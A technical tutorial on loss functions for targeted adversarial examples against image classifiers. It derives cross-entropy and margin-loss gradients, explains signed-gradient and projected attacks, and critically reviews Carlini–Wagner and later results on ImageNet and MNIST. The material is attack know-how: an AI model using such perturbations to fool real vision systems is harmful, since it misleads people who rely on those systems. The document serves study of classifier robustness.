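# Loss functions for targeted adversarial examples in image classifiers, and how visible the results are

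## What a targeted adversarial example is and how one is computed

A targeted adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and showed several unrelated photographs that the network AlexNet classified as an ostrich after they added a faint pattern to each. Across 64 such images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

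The attacker finds the pattern by minimising a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how far the classifier's output is from the output the attacker wants. The attacker can choose among several loss functions, and the choice affects whether the attack works, whether the altered image also fools classifiers the attacker could not inspect, what the pattern looks like, and how easily people notice it. The usual starting point is cross-entropy, the loss people ordinarily use to train classifiers.

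Because the same loss appears in both places, "training objective" can mislead here. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until the loss on labelled images is low. An attack runs the same machinery on a different variable: as the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put it, the attacker treats the weights as fixed and optimises over the input. So the objective changes the image. In some attacks it changes a second network instead, a generator that produces perturbations, but the classifier under attack still stays exactly as it was. (Adversarial training, in which a defender trains a classifier on attacked images to harden it, does change the classifier's weights. It is a defence and a separate subject.)

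### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, a colour image is a long list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. The network turns this list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, written z, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

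pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities sum to 1. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a classifier has three classes. It receives an image of the source class, the class the image really shows, and an attacker wants it to output a different class, the target class.

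| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 8 | 0.9966 |
| Target | 2 | 0.0025 |
| Third class | 1 | 0.0009 |

Logits that look fairly close together give very lopsided probabilities because softmax exponentiates them. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The logit margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, shows how close the attack is to succeeding. Here it is 2 − 8 = −6, and the attack succeeds once it is positive.

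NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker selects the class, from untargeted ones, where any incorrect class will do. An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy loss of the true class, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a confident prediction of any wrong label maximises this loss. In the three-class example, the attack can raise either of the two lower logits above the source, whichever route is shorter. A targeted attack has to raise one particular logit above both of the others. This is only slightly harder with three classes, but ImageNet, the standard photograph dataset for this research, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes, compared with one for a targeted attack.

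Pushing an image away from its source class tends to move it into a similar class, so it does not solve the targeted problem. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

### Two ways to pose the problem

"Altered slightly" needs a measure. Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

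- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is ordinary Euclidean distance. It adds up changes over the whole image.
- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one colour value. It ignores how many values change.

The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. If a single colour value changes from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image shifts by 16/255, a common limit, the L-infinity norm is only 0.063 but the L2 norm is about 24. Neither norm measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

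The original formulation looks for the closest image that works. Szegedy and colleagues asked for the δ with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier outputs the target class and every pixel value stays in its valid range. The trouble is that "the classifier outputs the target class" is a yes-or-no condition, with no slope for an optimiser to follow. The standard remedy is to replace the condition with a loss L that falls as the output approaches the target, and to minimise a weighted sum. In Carlini and Wagner's version:

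minimise ‖δ‖ + c · L(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ in its valid range

Here t is the target class and c is a positive constant, in effect an exchange rate between distance and loss. If c is too small, the optimiser barely touches the image and the class does not change. If c is too large, the class changes but the perturbation is bigger than it needed to be. Attackers therefore try several values and look for the smallest that succeeds. (Szegedy and colleagues attached their constant to the distance rather than the loss, so a large c in their paper has the opposite effect.)

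The other formulation fixes the size in advance. The attacker chooses a perturbation budget ε and does as well as possible within it:

minimise L(x + δ, t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and valid pixel values

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalised this view in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, letting the attacker choose any perturbation from an allowed set. Their formulation is for untargeted attacks, where the attacker maximises the loss for the true class. In the targeted version, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the target class.

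The first formulation yields a distance for each image, showing how small a change was enough, while the second yields a success rate at a given perturbation size. The fixed-budget problem does not reward smaller perturbations, so an attack generally uses most of its budget. If two losses are given the same budget and one result is easier to see, the L-infinity norm usually won't explain why.

### One step of the attack

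Most fixed-budget attacks use some version of the procedure that Kurakin and colleagues described. Start from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeat:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for every colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The minus sign moves each value in the direction that reduces the loss. The step size α is how far each value moves; Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

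Clip is the projection. It returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed value, and for an L-infinity budget it can treat every value separately:

Clip(x′) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } }

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If its gradient is positive, the first step lowers the value to 119. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 112 after eight steps. A ninth step would lower it to 111, so the clip puts it back at 112. A value that starts at 3 may range only from 0 to 11, because colour values cannot go below 0.

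Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so a colour value whose entry is 0.5 and one whose entry is 0.0000005 both move by exactly α. This follows from the L-infinity limit. Over a small enough region the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ changes it by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ are the gradient's entries. The limit lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others, so the best choice is to move every colour value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss then falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With a couple of hundred thousand entries, many tiny contributions can add up to a large change in the output. An L2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, so moving one value further leaves less room to move the others, and the best linear step is proportional to the gradient.

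Multiplying or dividing a loss by a thousand therefore leaves every signed step the same. A gradient that shrinks as the attack proceeds doesn't slow it down either, as long as the computer can still tell the gradient from zero. Changing the relative weight of a loss's parts, however, can change a signed step. If one part raises the target's logit and another lowers the source's, reweighting them can flip the gradient's sign at some pixels. In the distance-plus-loss formulation, the size of the loss gradient matters at every step because it is added to the gradient of the distance.

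Discarding the gradient's size and keeping only its sign apparently makes attacks slightly less successful. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked a variant that gives larger steps to pixels with larger gradients. They computed untargeted attacks on one network and tested them on thirteen, including that one. The variant's average success rate was 31.4%, against 27.7% for the plain signed version.

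The fast gradient sign method is a one-step form that uses the whole budget at once. It takes little computation, but it relies on the linear approximation holding all the way to the edge of the budget. Repeating the step helps a great deal. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the iterated version, aimed at the class the network rated least likely, produced images that the network misclassified more than 99% of the time. Mądry and colleagues called the iterated procedure projected gradient descent, the name most papers now use. For each of five images from two small datasets, they ran an untargeted version from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that the starting point matters little for those networks and that loss, though it doesn't rule out a rare better solution that gradients do not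 lead to.

### Which target, and which model

A success rate for targeted attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. Carlini and Wagner used three rules. The average case picks a wrong class at random. The best case attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest, and the worst case reports the hardest. (On ImageNet they sampled 100 classes to save time.) With their most effective loss, on small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the mean L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest, and the attack always succeeded in all three cases. A good untargeted attack would achieve roughly the easiest-target figure, so a random target required nearly twice as much distortion as an untargeted attack, and the hardest target about three times as much. Kurakin and colleagues instead targeted the class to which the classifier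 assigned the lowest probability for the clean image, which is usually very unlike the source.

The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the victim. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works. Perturbations computed on one small digit classifier made a similar one misclassify 20.3% of images, while larger random noise caused no errors.

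Transfer is much less reliable than white-box success. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the untargeted version of the iterated signed attack on the network Inception-v3. The resulting images fooled Inception-v3 99.9% of the time and three other normally trained networks between 8.9% and 14.8% of the time. The one-step attack did worse on Inception-v3 (64.6%) but better on the other three (21.7% to 23.5%). They attribute this to overfitting, in which repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share.

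Transfer is even harder when the attack must produce a particular class. The targeted transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to the target class. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest untargeted method that combined several surrogates averaged 74.1% over thirteen models, but the same method averaged 40.5% when given a target. The plain version of the combined attack fell from 66.8% to 26.2% on average, and from 32.2% to zero on ViT, whose design is quite different from that of the surrogates. Some of this gap arises because the untargeted rate includes images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack. But the targeted attacks also had the advantage of more iterations, with a standard setting of 300 against 10 for the untargeted attacks.

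The allowance of 300 iterations corrects an earlier practice of stopping attacks after only a few. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this practice long led researchers to overestimate the difficulty of targeted transfer, and that even conventional signed-gradient attacks, combined with simple transfer techniques, do well if they run for long enough.

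## How cross-entropy pushes an image toward the target class

Cross-entropy targeting minimises L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. The loss is zero when p_t is 1 and grows without limit as p_t approaches zero. In the three-class example, p_t starts at 0.0025, which gives a loss of 6.0.

### The gradient at the logits

Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

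L = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now differentiate with respect to a single logit zᵢ. The first term contributes −1 if class i is the target and 0 if it is not. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just the softmax probability pᵢ again. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where y is the one-hot target, a list with 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. An attack moves against the gradient. It therefore raises the target's logit with strength 1 − p_t and lowers each rival, meaning each of the other classes, with a strength equal to that rival's own probability. The entries sum to zero, as they should when only the differences between logits matter.

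| Stage | Logits (source, target, third) | Loss | Gradient (source, target, third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 0.997, −0.998, 0.001 |
| Source and target level | 5, 5, 1 | 0.70 | 0.495, −0.505, 0.009 |
| Well past success | 2, 12, 1 | 0.00006 | 0.00005, −0.00006, 0.00002 |

At the start, cross-entropy acts almost entirely to raise the target's logit and lower the source's. It barely affects the third class, which has very little probability. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes the limiting case, in which the classifier is completely certain of its current class, as a "label-flip" vector, with +1 for the target, −1 for the current class and 0 for the rest. When the source and target logits are equal, the gradient is still about half its original size. Once the target's logit leads by 10, the gradient is about 16,000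 times smaller than at the start.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for three regions. When some other class has a probability of at least 0.9, the gradient is approximately that of the current class's logit minus the target's. When no class reaches 0.9, the gradient is a weighted sum over the rival classes, with weights that sum to less than one. When the target reaches 0.9, the paper approximates the gradient as zero. This approximation is rough near the boundary, since at a target probability of exactly 0.9 the target's entry is still a tenth of its maximum.

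Ozbulak and colleagues also measured how quickly different losses change a prediction. They attacked the network ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images and rescaled every step so that each loss added the same total amount of perturbation per iteration. Cross-entropy needed 55 iterations on average, compared with 80 for the logit loss (which only raises the target's logit) and 95 for a margin loss. The formula fits the difference between cross-entropy and the logit loss, because cross-entropy also lowers the source's logit. It does not explain why the margin loss was slower, since that loss does both too. They adjusted the weights of the margin loss's two parts separately, which may account for some of the difference. The number of iterations also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the margin loss.

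A well-known account by Carlini and Wagner instead places cross-entropy's weakness at the start of the attack. They argued that its gradient averages about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and rises to about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. This pattern fits a loss built on the target's probability rather than its logarithm. The derivative of p_t with respect to the target's logit is p_t(1 − p_t), which is only 0.0025 at the start of the worked example. Taking the logarithm divides this by p_t and leaves 1 − p_t, or 0.998. The gradient of the negative logarithm can therefore be tiny at the start only if the logits barely respond to the pixels.

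Untargeted cross-entropy does start with a weak gradient. The attacker raises the loss of the source class, whose gradient entry has size 1 − p_source, or 0.003 in the example. On images where the classifier is extremely confident, the computed loss can be exactly zero, and *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces failed attacks to such images. A targeted attack on the same images would start with a nearly full-size gradient.

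### From the logits back to the pixels

The attacker cannot set the logits directly, only the pixels. Between the two lies the network, and its last layer is simple enough to write out. That layer receives a list of numbers φ, the last-layer features, and computes each logit as zᵢ = Wᵢ · φ + bᵢ, where Wᵢ holds the weights for class i and bᵢ is a constant. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the features is

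∂L/∂φ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) Wᵢ = −W_t + Σᵢ pᵢWᵢ

Because the probabilities sum to one, W_t equals Σᵢ pᵢW_t, and the two parts combine into the form that Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive:

∂L/∂φ = Σᵢ −pᵢ (W_t − Wᵢ)

The target's own term is zero. Every other term moves the features toward the target's weights and away from one other class's weights, in proportion to that class's probability. Multiplying the sum of these terms by the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel gives the direction in which the pixels move. That rate depends on the network and the image but is the same for every loss computed from the logits. At a given image, the gradients of two such losses can therefore differ only in how strongly they weight each class.

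*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with less lopsided weights. Classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the attacker targets C. Cross-entropy raises C with strength 0.93 and lowers A with strength 0.64 and B with strength 0.29, so nearly a third of the downward push goes to B, even though it isn't the most likely class. A margin loss would lower only A until B overtook it.

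### When the target has won

If the target's probability is above one half, the attack has succeeded, because the other classes share what remains and none of them can match the target. A cross-entropy loss below log 2 (about 0.693) therefore guarantees success, however many classes there are.

The classifier can also output the target class when its probability is below 0.5. With logits of 2.0 for the source, 2.1 for the target and 1.9 for the third class, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30, so the classifier outputs the target even though the loss is 1.0. With K classes, the highest probability is always at least 1/K, so on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a target with a probability only slightly above 0.001 could in principle have the highest. An attacker therefore can't tell from a loss between 0.693 and 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) whether an ImageNet attack has worked, and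 has to look at the predicted class.

One of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner tried, max(0.5 − p_t, 0), reaches zero only when the target has at least half the probability, so minimizing it can keep changing an image that the classifier already assigns to the target. Cross-entropy has no stopping point, because its gradient shrinks after the attack succeeds but, in exact arithmetic, never reaches zero.

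### Does the fading gradient explain weak attacks?

Targeted attacks with cross-entropy often transfer poorly to other models, and the usual explanation is that the gradient shrinks as the attack proceeds. This explanation goes back to *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020), which pointed to the gradient formula pᵢ − yᵢ and observed that the gradient tends to vanish. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) similarly argued that the target's entry, −1 + p_t, soon approaches zero, after which further iterations bring little improvement. The explanation is still common. *S4ST* (2024) derives it again in an appendix, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients among the special difficulties of targeted attacks.

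The formula is right, but most of these attacks take signed steps, and a signed step ignores the size of the gradient. To see what remains, separate size from direction. Write qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_t) for rival i's share of the probability that the target does not have. The gradient at the pixels is then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_t) · Σ qᵢ (∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓzᵢ), summing over the rivals

The target's growing lead shrinks the gradient only through the factor 1 − p_t. This factor is positive and the same for every pixel, so it cannot change the sign of any pixel's gradient. The shares qᵢ do not depend on the target's logit, since they are the softmax of the rivals' logits.

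With two classes, the target has only one rival, which holds all of the non-target probability. The gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss (before any stopping point) then differ only by the factor 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability. Their signed steps are identical until the cross-entropy gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent accurately.

With more than two classes, the two losses can change a pixel in opposite directions because they weight the target's rivals differently. In the worked example, the source class starts with 0.999 of the rivals' combined probability. When the logits of the source, target and third class are 2, 12 and 1, the source's share is 0.73 and the third class has the other 0.27. Suppose that slightly brightening a pixel raises the source's logit at a rate of 1, lowers the third class's at a rate of 4 and leaves the target's unchanged.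 The margin loss includes only the highest rival, the source, so reducing this loss darkens the pixel. Reducing cross-entropy also darkens it at the start. At the later stage, the cross-entropy gradient for this pixel has the sign of 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4, which is negative, so reducing cross-entropy brightens the pixel.

The shift can be much larger with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose the source has a logit of 8 and each of the 998 other rivals has a logit of 0. The source then receives 75% of the downward push. If the attack lowers the source's logit to 4, its share falls to 5%, and the other 95% goes to classes that were never close to winning. The margin loss would still put all of the downward push on the source. Real logits are less uniform than this, but cross-entropy still tends to spread the push over more classes as the leading rival's logit falls toward the others.

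For signed attacks, it is more useful to ask whether cross-entropy pushes in a good direction, and Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that direction matters. They compared the logit loss with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, whose gradient at the logits also keeps a constant size until the loss reaches its stopping point. The margin loss transferred consistently worse than the logit loss, and early in the attack it did worse even than cross-entropy, so a fading gradient is probably not the whole problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit, which would be a problem of direction. They did not isolate this effect experimentally, so I consider the explanation plausible but not established.

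### Where the size of the gradient does matter

Many transfer attacks use momentum, a running total of past gradients, and take the sign of the total. In the standard version, the attack first divides each new gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

g ← μg + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The constant μ, usually 1, sets how much of the old total to keep. The division removes the factor 1 − p_t before the gradient enters the total, so late gradients count as much as early ones. Zhao and colleagues give this version themselves, so it is odd that they blame the gradient's size.

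Without the division, the explanation works. If the total already holds ten gradients of ordinary size and the next one is 16,000 times smaller, it can flip the sign only at pixels where the total is almost zero. The attack keeps repeating its old direction until the pixels reach the edge of the budget, and then the image nearly stops changing. Size does matter in the algorithm that Li and colleagues print for their own method, because it adds gradients without rescaling them. They called the repetition "noise curing" and showed that successive perturbations in a cross-entropy attack became very similar. But that demonstration averaged only ten images and, as they acknowledge, used the standard, rescaled momentum. The similarity they measured must therefore come from momentum itself or from gradients that point the same way, not from fading gradients.

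The size of the gradient also matters when an attacker adds cross-entropy to another term. If the attacker sums the losses of several surrogates, each surrogate's gradient is scaled by its own factor 1 − p_t. A surrogate that already assigns the image to the target with near certainty contributes almost nothing, so the others mostly determine the signed step. Averaging the surrogates' logits first, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this. In the distance-plus-loss formulation, the distance term's gradient does not fade in the same way, so past a certain confidence it outweighs the cross-entropy gradient and pulls the image back toward the original.

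Finally, computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the target's probability rounds to exactly one at a logit margin of about 17, and its entry in the gradient becomes zero. Ozbulak and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient does not help once the gradient is zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of underflow and rounding as key sources of error in cross-entropy attacks.

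## Margin losses and the search for the smallest perturbation

An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation wants the target class to score only slightly higher than every other class. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the target has the highest score, so the distance term has to keep the image from changing more than necessary. A margin loss compares the target's logit with the highest other logit and can reach its minimum as soon as the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses in the same distance-plus-loss attack and chose a margin loss, reporting that cross-entropy did worst. Their results support the choice of a margin loss better than the claim that cross-entropy did worst.

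### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner asked for a function f that is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target class. Write p_r and z_r for the probability and logit of the highest rival, and softplus(u) for log(1 + exp(u)), a smooth version of max(u, 0). The seven candidates, as printed, are:

| Built on | Objective | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | f1 | −(cross-entropy) + 1 |
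| Cross-entropy, probably | f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) |
| Probabilities | f2 | max(p_r − p_t, 0) |
| Probabilities | f3 | softplus(p_r − p_t) − log 2 |
| Probabilities | f4 | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) |
| Logits | f6 | max(z_r − z_t, 0) |
| Logits | f7 | softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 |

The experiments cannot have used two of these formulas as printed. Minimising f1 would raise the cross-entropy and so make the target less likely. Reversing the sign gives cross-entropy minus 1, which reaches zero when the target's probability is 0.37 with natural logarithms, or 0.5 with logarithms to base 2. Neither threshold is exactly the point at which the attack succeeds.

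The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because a probability cannot exceed one. The simplest repair is −log(2p_t), which is zero when the target's probability is one half. But this equals cross-entropy minus a constant, so f5 would have the same gradient as the repaired f1. Another repair, log(2 − 2p_t), also crosses zero at one half, but its gradient is tiny when the target is unlikely. The results help to choose between these repairs.

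### Stopping at the boundary

While the highest rival's logit exceeds the target's, the gradient of f6 with respect to the logits is −1 for the target, +1 for that rival and 0 for every other class. In the three-class example, with logits of 8, 2 and 1, f6 starts at 6, and the attack raises the target's logit and lowers the source's with equal, constant strength. Once the target's logit matches the highest rival's, f6 and its gradient are both zero.

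Once the target class takes the lead, only the distance term acts, pulling the image back toward the original. When the target loses its lead, the loss gradient returns at full strength and pushes the image toward the target class again. The attack therefore hovers around the boundary between the two classes, and the attacker can keep the successful image closest to the original.

A one-dimensional example shows what this does to the constant c, the exchange rate between distance and loss. Suppose there are only two classes, the source leads by 6, and moving the image a distance d in the best direction closes the gap at a rate of 2 per unit. The smallest successful perturbation has d = 3. With the squared distance, which Carlini and Wagner use in their final L2 attack, the two problems are:

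- Margin loss: minimise d² + c · max(6 − 2d, 0)
- Cross-entropy: minimise d² + c · log(1 + exp(6 − 2d))

For the margin loss, the minimum is at d = c when c is below 3, so the image stops short of the boundary. Any c of 3 or more gives exactly d = 3. For cross-entropy, only c = 6 gives d = 3. If the attacker sets c ten times too high, the margin loss still gives 3, but cross-entropy gives about 4.3, because its gradient keeps pushing the image past the boundary until it is small enough for the distance term to balance it. The two losses find the same perturbation when c is well chosen, so the advantage of the margin loss in this setting is that too large a c does not make the perturbation larger.

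Real networks are not linear, and in them a large c can lead to larger perturbations even with the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner ran f6 on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. In their explanation, a large c makes the first steps move the image in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, almost regardless of distance, so the image ends up at a more distant part of the boundary. They therefore search for the smallest c with which the attack succeeds. This rule gave a distance within 5% of the smallest found with any c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

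Sometimes an attacker wants the target to win by more than a hair. The version of f6 that Carlini and Wagner adopted has a confidence setting, κ (kappa):

f = max(z_r − z_t, −κ)

The gradient now stays nonzero until the target class leads by κ. In the one-dimensional example, κ = 5 moves the stopping point from d = 3 to d = 5.5. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when looking for the smallest perturbation. They proposed high-confidence examples for transferring an attack from an ordinary network to one hardened by defensive distillation.

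With κ at zero, the result lies so close to the boundary that rounding can undo the attack. The optimiser works with continuous pixel values, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if this weakens the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this repair never failed.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

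Carlini and Wagner tested each objective on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c by binary search, running 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable using past gradients. This gave 200,000 steps per instance, so a poor result is unlikely to be due to stopping the attack too early. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly.

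They also compared three ways of keeping pixel values valid. Projected descent clips the image after each step. Clipped descent puts the clipping inside the loss. The third method, a change of variables, writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w instead. With the change of variables, the results were:

| Objective | Mean L2, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
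|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f2 (probability margin) | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f3 (smooth probability margin) | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f4 (target probability) | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f5 (probably cross-entropy) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| f6 (logit margin) | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f7 (smooth logit margin) | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The mean distortions include only successful attacks, which makes the probability-based objectives look much better than they were. The probability margin f2 has the lowest mean in the table because it failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the ones that needed the most distortion. For the hardest targets, its mean fell to 2.93 while the mean for f6 rose to 6.03, but the lower figure isn't a better result because it covers only the easiest 18% of cases.

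Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer and say the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three. Cross-entropy did have the highest mean perturbation for random targets, but it never failed, and its mean was only 25% above that of f6. Across all three ways of choosing targets and all three ways of keeping pixels valid, the gap ranged from 18% to 34%. The difference is real, but replacing clipped descent with projected descent also changed the mean for f6 by about 20%. The three objectives built on probabilities can more reasonably be called the worst.

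The table covers only MNIST. Carlini and Wagner say they left out the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, because the objectives ranked in the same order.

### Is a weak initial gradient to blame?

Their explanation starts from the constant c. If the loss has a very small gradient at the original image, c must be very large before the loss can outweigh the distance term. If the gradient then grows quickly, the same c makes the attack greedy. A fixed c works throughout only if the loss and distance terms stay roughly in balance.

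They also found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start. For f4, the average value of c found by their search was a million.

This account fits f4. If the target began about 14 logits behind the source, f4's gradient would be about 2⁻²⁰, the starting value they report, and the inverse of that is roughly a million, which matches c. The account also fits f2 and f3, whose gradients are small whenever the classifier is confident in a class other than the target. In the mild three-class example, where the target is only 6 logits behind, f2's gradient entries are already only about 0.006 for the source and −0.005 for the target. Harder targets usually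 start further behind, and all three objectives failed more often on them.

Carlini and Wagner extend the same argument to f1, but the cross-entropy gradient is nearly full-size at the start, as its formula shows. The results also suggest this, because f1 succeeded every time. If its gradient had started as small as f4's, it should have failed on many of the images where f4 failed.

The smooth margin loss f7 provides a sharper test because it is cross-entropy restricted to two classes, the target and its highest rival. The term softplus(z_r − z_t) equals −log( p_t / (p_t + p_r) ). In the three-class example, the target's entry in the gradient is −0.9975 for both f7 and ordinary cross-entropy, and both gradients fade in the same way once the target scores highest. If either property made cross-entropy a poor choice, f7 should also have performed poorly, but its mean distance of 3.53 was within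 2% of that for f6.

Ordinary cross-entropy differs from f7 in that it also lowers the classes below the highest rival. With ten digits, those classes could change the attack's path near the boundary, but the f5 results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to them. f5's 100% success rate argues against the repair log(2 − 2p_t), whose initial gradient would be as small as f4's. That leaves −log(2p_t), which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and so lowers the other classes in exactly the same way. If this reading is right, f5 averaged 3.58 and cross-entropy 4.35 even though they are versions of the same loss. The gap would then come from the implementation, perhaps from how the constant affected the search for c, and the experiment would be weak evidence that cross-entropy itself finds larger perturbations.

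The weighted sum probably also contributes to the failures of the probability-based losses. *TEAM* (2020), by Qian, Zhang and colleagues, avoids the sum, so it needs no constant c to compensate for a small gradient. It approximates the network by a second-order Taylor expansion, which includes curvature as well as slope, and maximises an objective within a distance limit that it raises in steps of 0.1 until the attack succeeds. On MNIST with random targets, maximising the target's probability succeeded every time at a mean L2 distance of 2.1, compared with 1.84 for maximising its logit. The distances are not comparable with those of Carlini and Wagner, because the networks and optimisers differ, but the failures disappeared, as their account of f4 would predict.

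In the same experiment, the logit margin succeeded on only 75.2% of random MNIST targets, with a mean distance of 5.12, which reverses the order that Carlini and Wagner found. Qian and colleagues suggest that increasing the margin is not closely related to confidence in the target class, but that is hard to accept, because a positive margin is the definition of success. A sign error may be a simpler explanation. Their objective subtracts the highest rival's score, but their expanded version of it adds that score. If the code contains the same error, the attack would have raised the rival's score along with the target's. The result is too doubtful to count against margin losses.

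### Cross-entropy on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner outright. With every step rescaled to the same total size, cross-entropy was the fastest loss and reached the target class with the smallest total L2 perturbation. The margin loss needed more iterations than the logit loss but produced less total distortion, so the order of the losses in this experiment depends on whether they are ranked by speed or by distortion.

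The rescaling changes which loss is fastest. When Ozbulak and colleagues instead multiplied every gradient by the same constant, signed cross-entropy was the fastest, averaging 80 iterations, ahead of unsigned cross-entropy (114), the margin loss (126) and the logit loss (134). Taking the sign makes each step much larger. Once they equalised the steps, signed cross-entropy became the slowest, at 116 iterations. Iteration counts from attacks with different step sizes are therefore a poor basis for comparing the losses.

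The two studies also measured different things:

| | Carlini and Wagner | Ozbulak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Distance term | Yes, with a search over c | None |
| Steps | 10,000 Adam steps for each c | 250 gradient steps |
| Distance recorded | Closest success found | First arrival at the target class |
| Confidence setting | κ = 0 | κ = 20 |

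The findings of Carlini and Wagner and of Ozbulak and colleagues can both be true, because they measured different things. Carlini and Wagner estimated the distance to the closest adversarial example. Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the image before it first succeeds, with nothing to pull the image back towards the original afterwards. An attack that reaches the decision boundary quickly may not reach it at the nearest point, but a distance term can then bring the image closer to the original over thousands of further steps.

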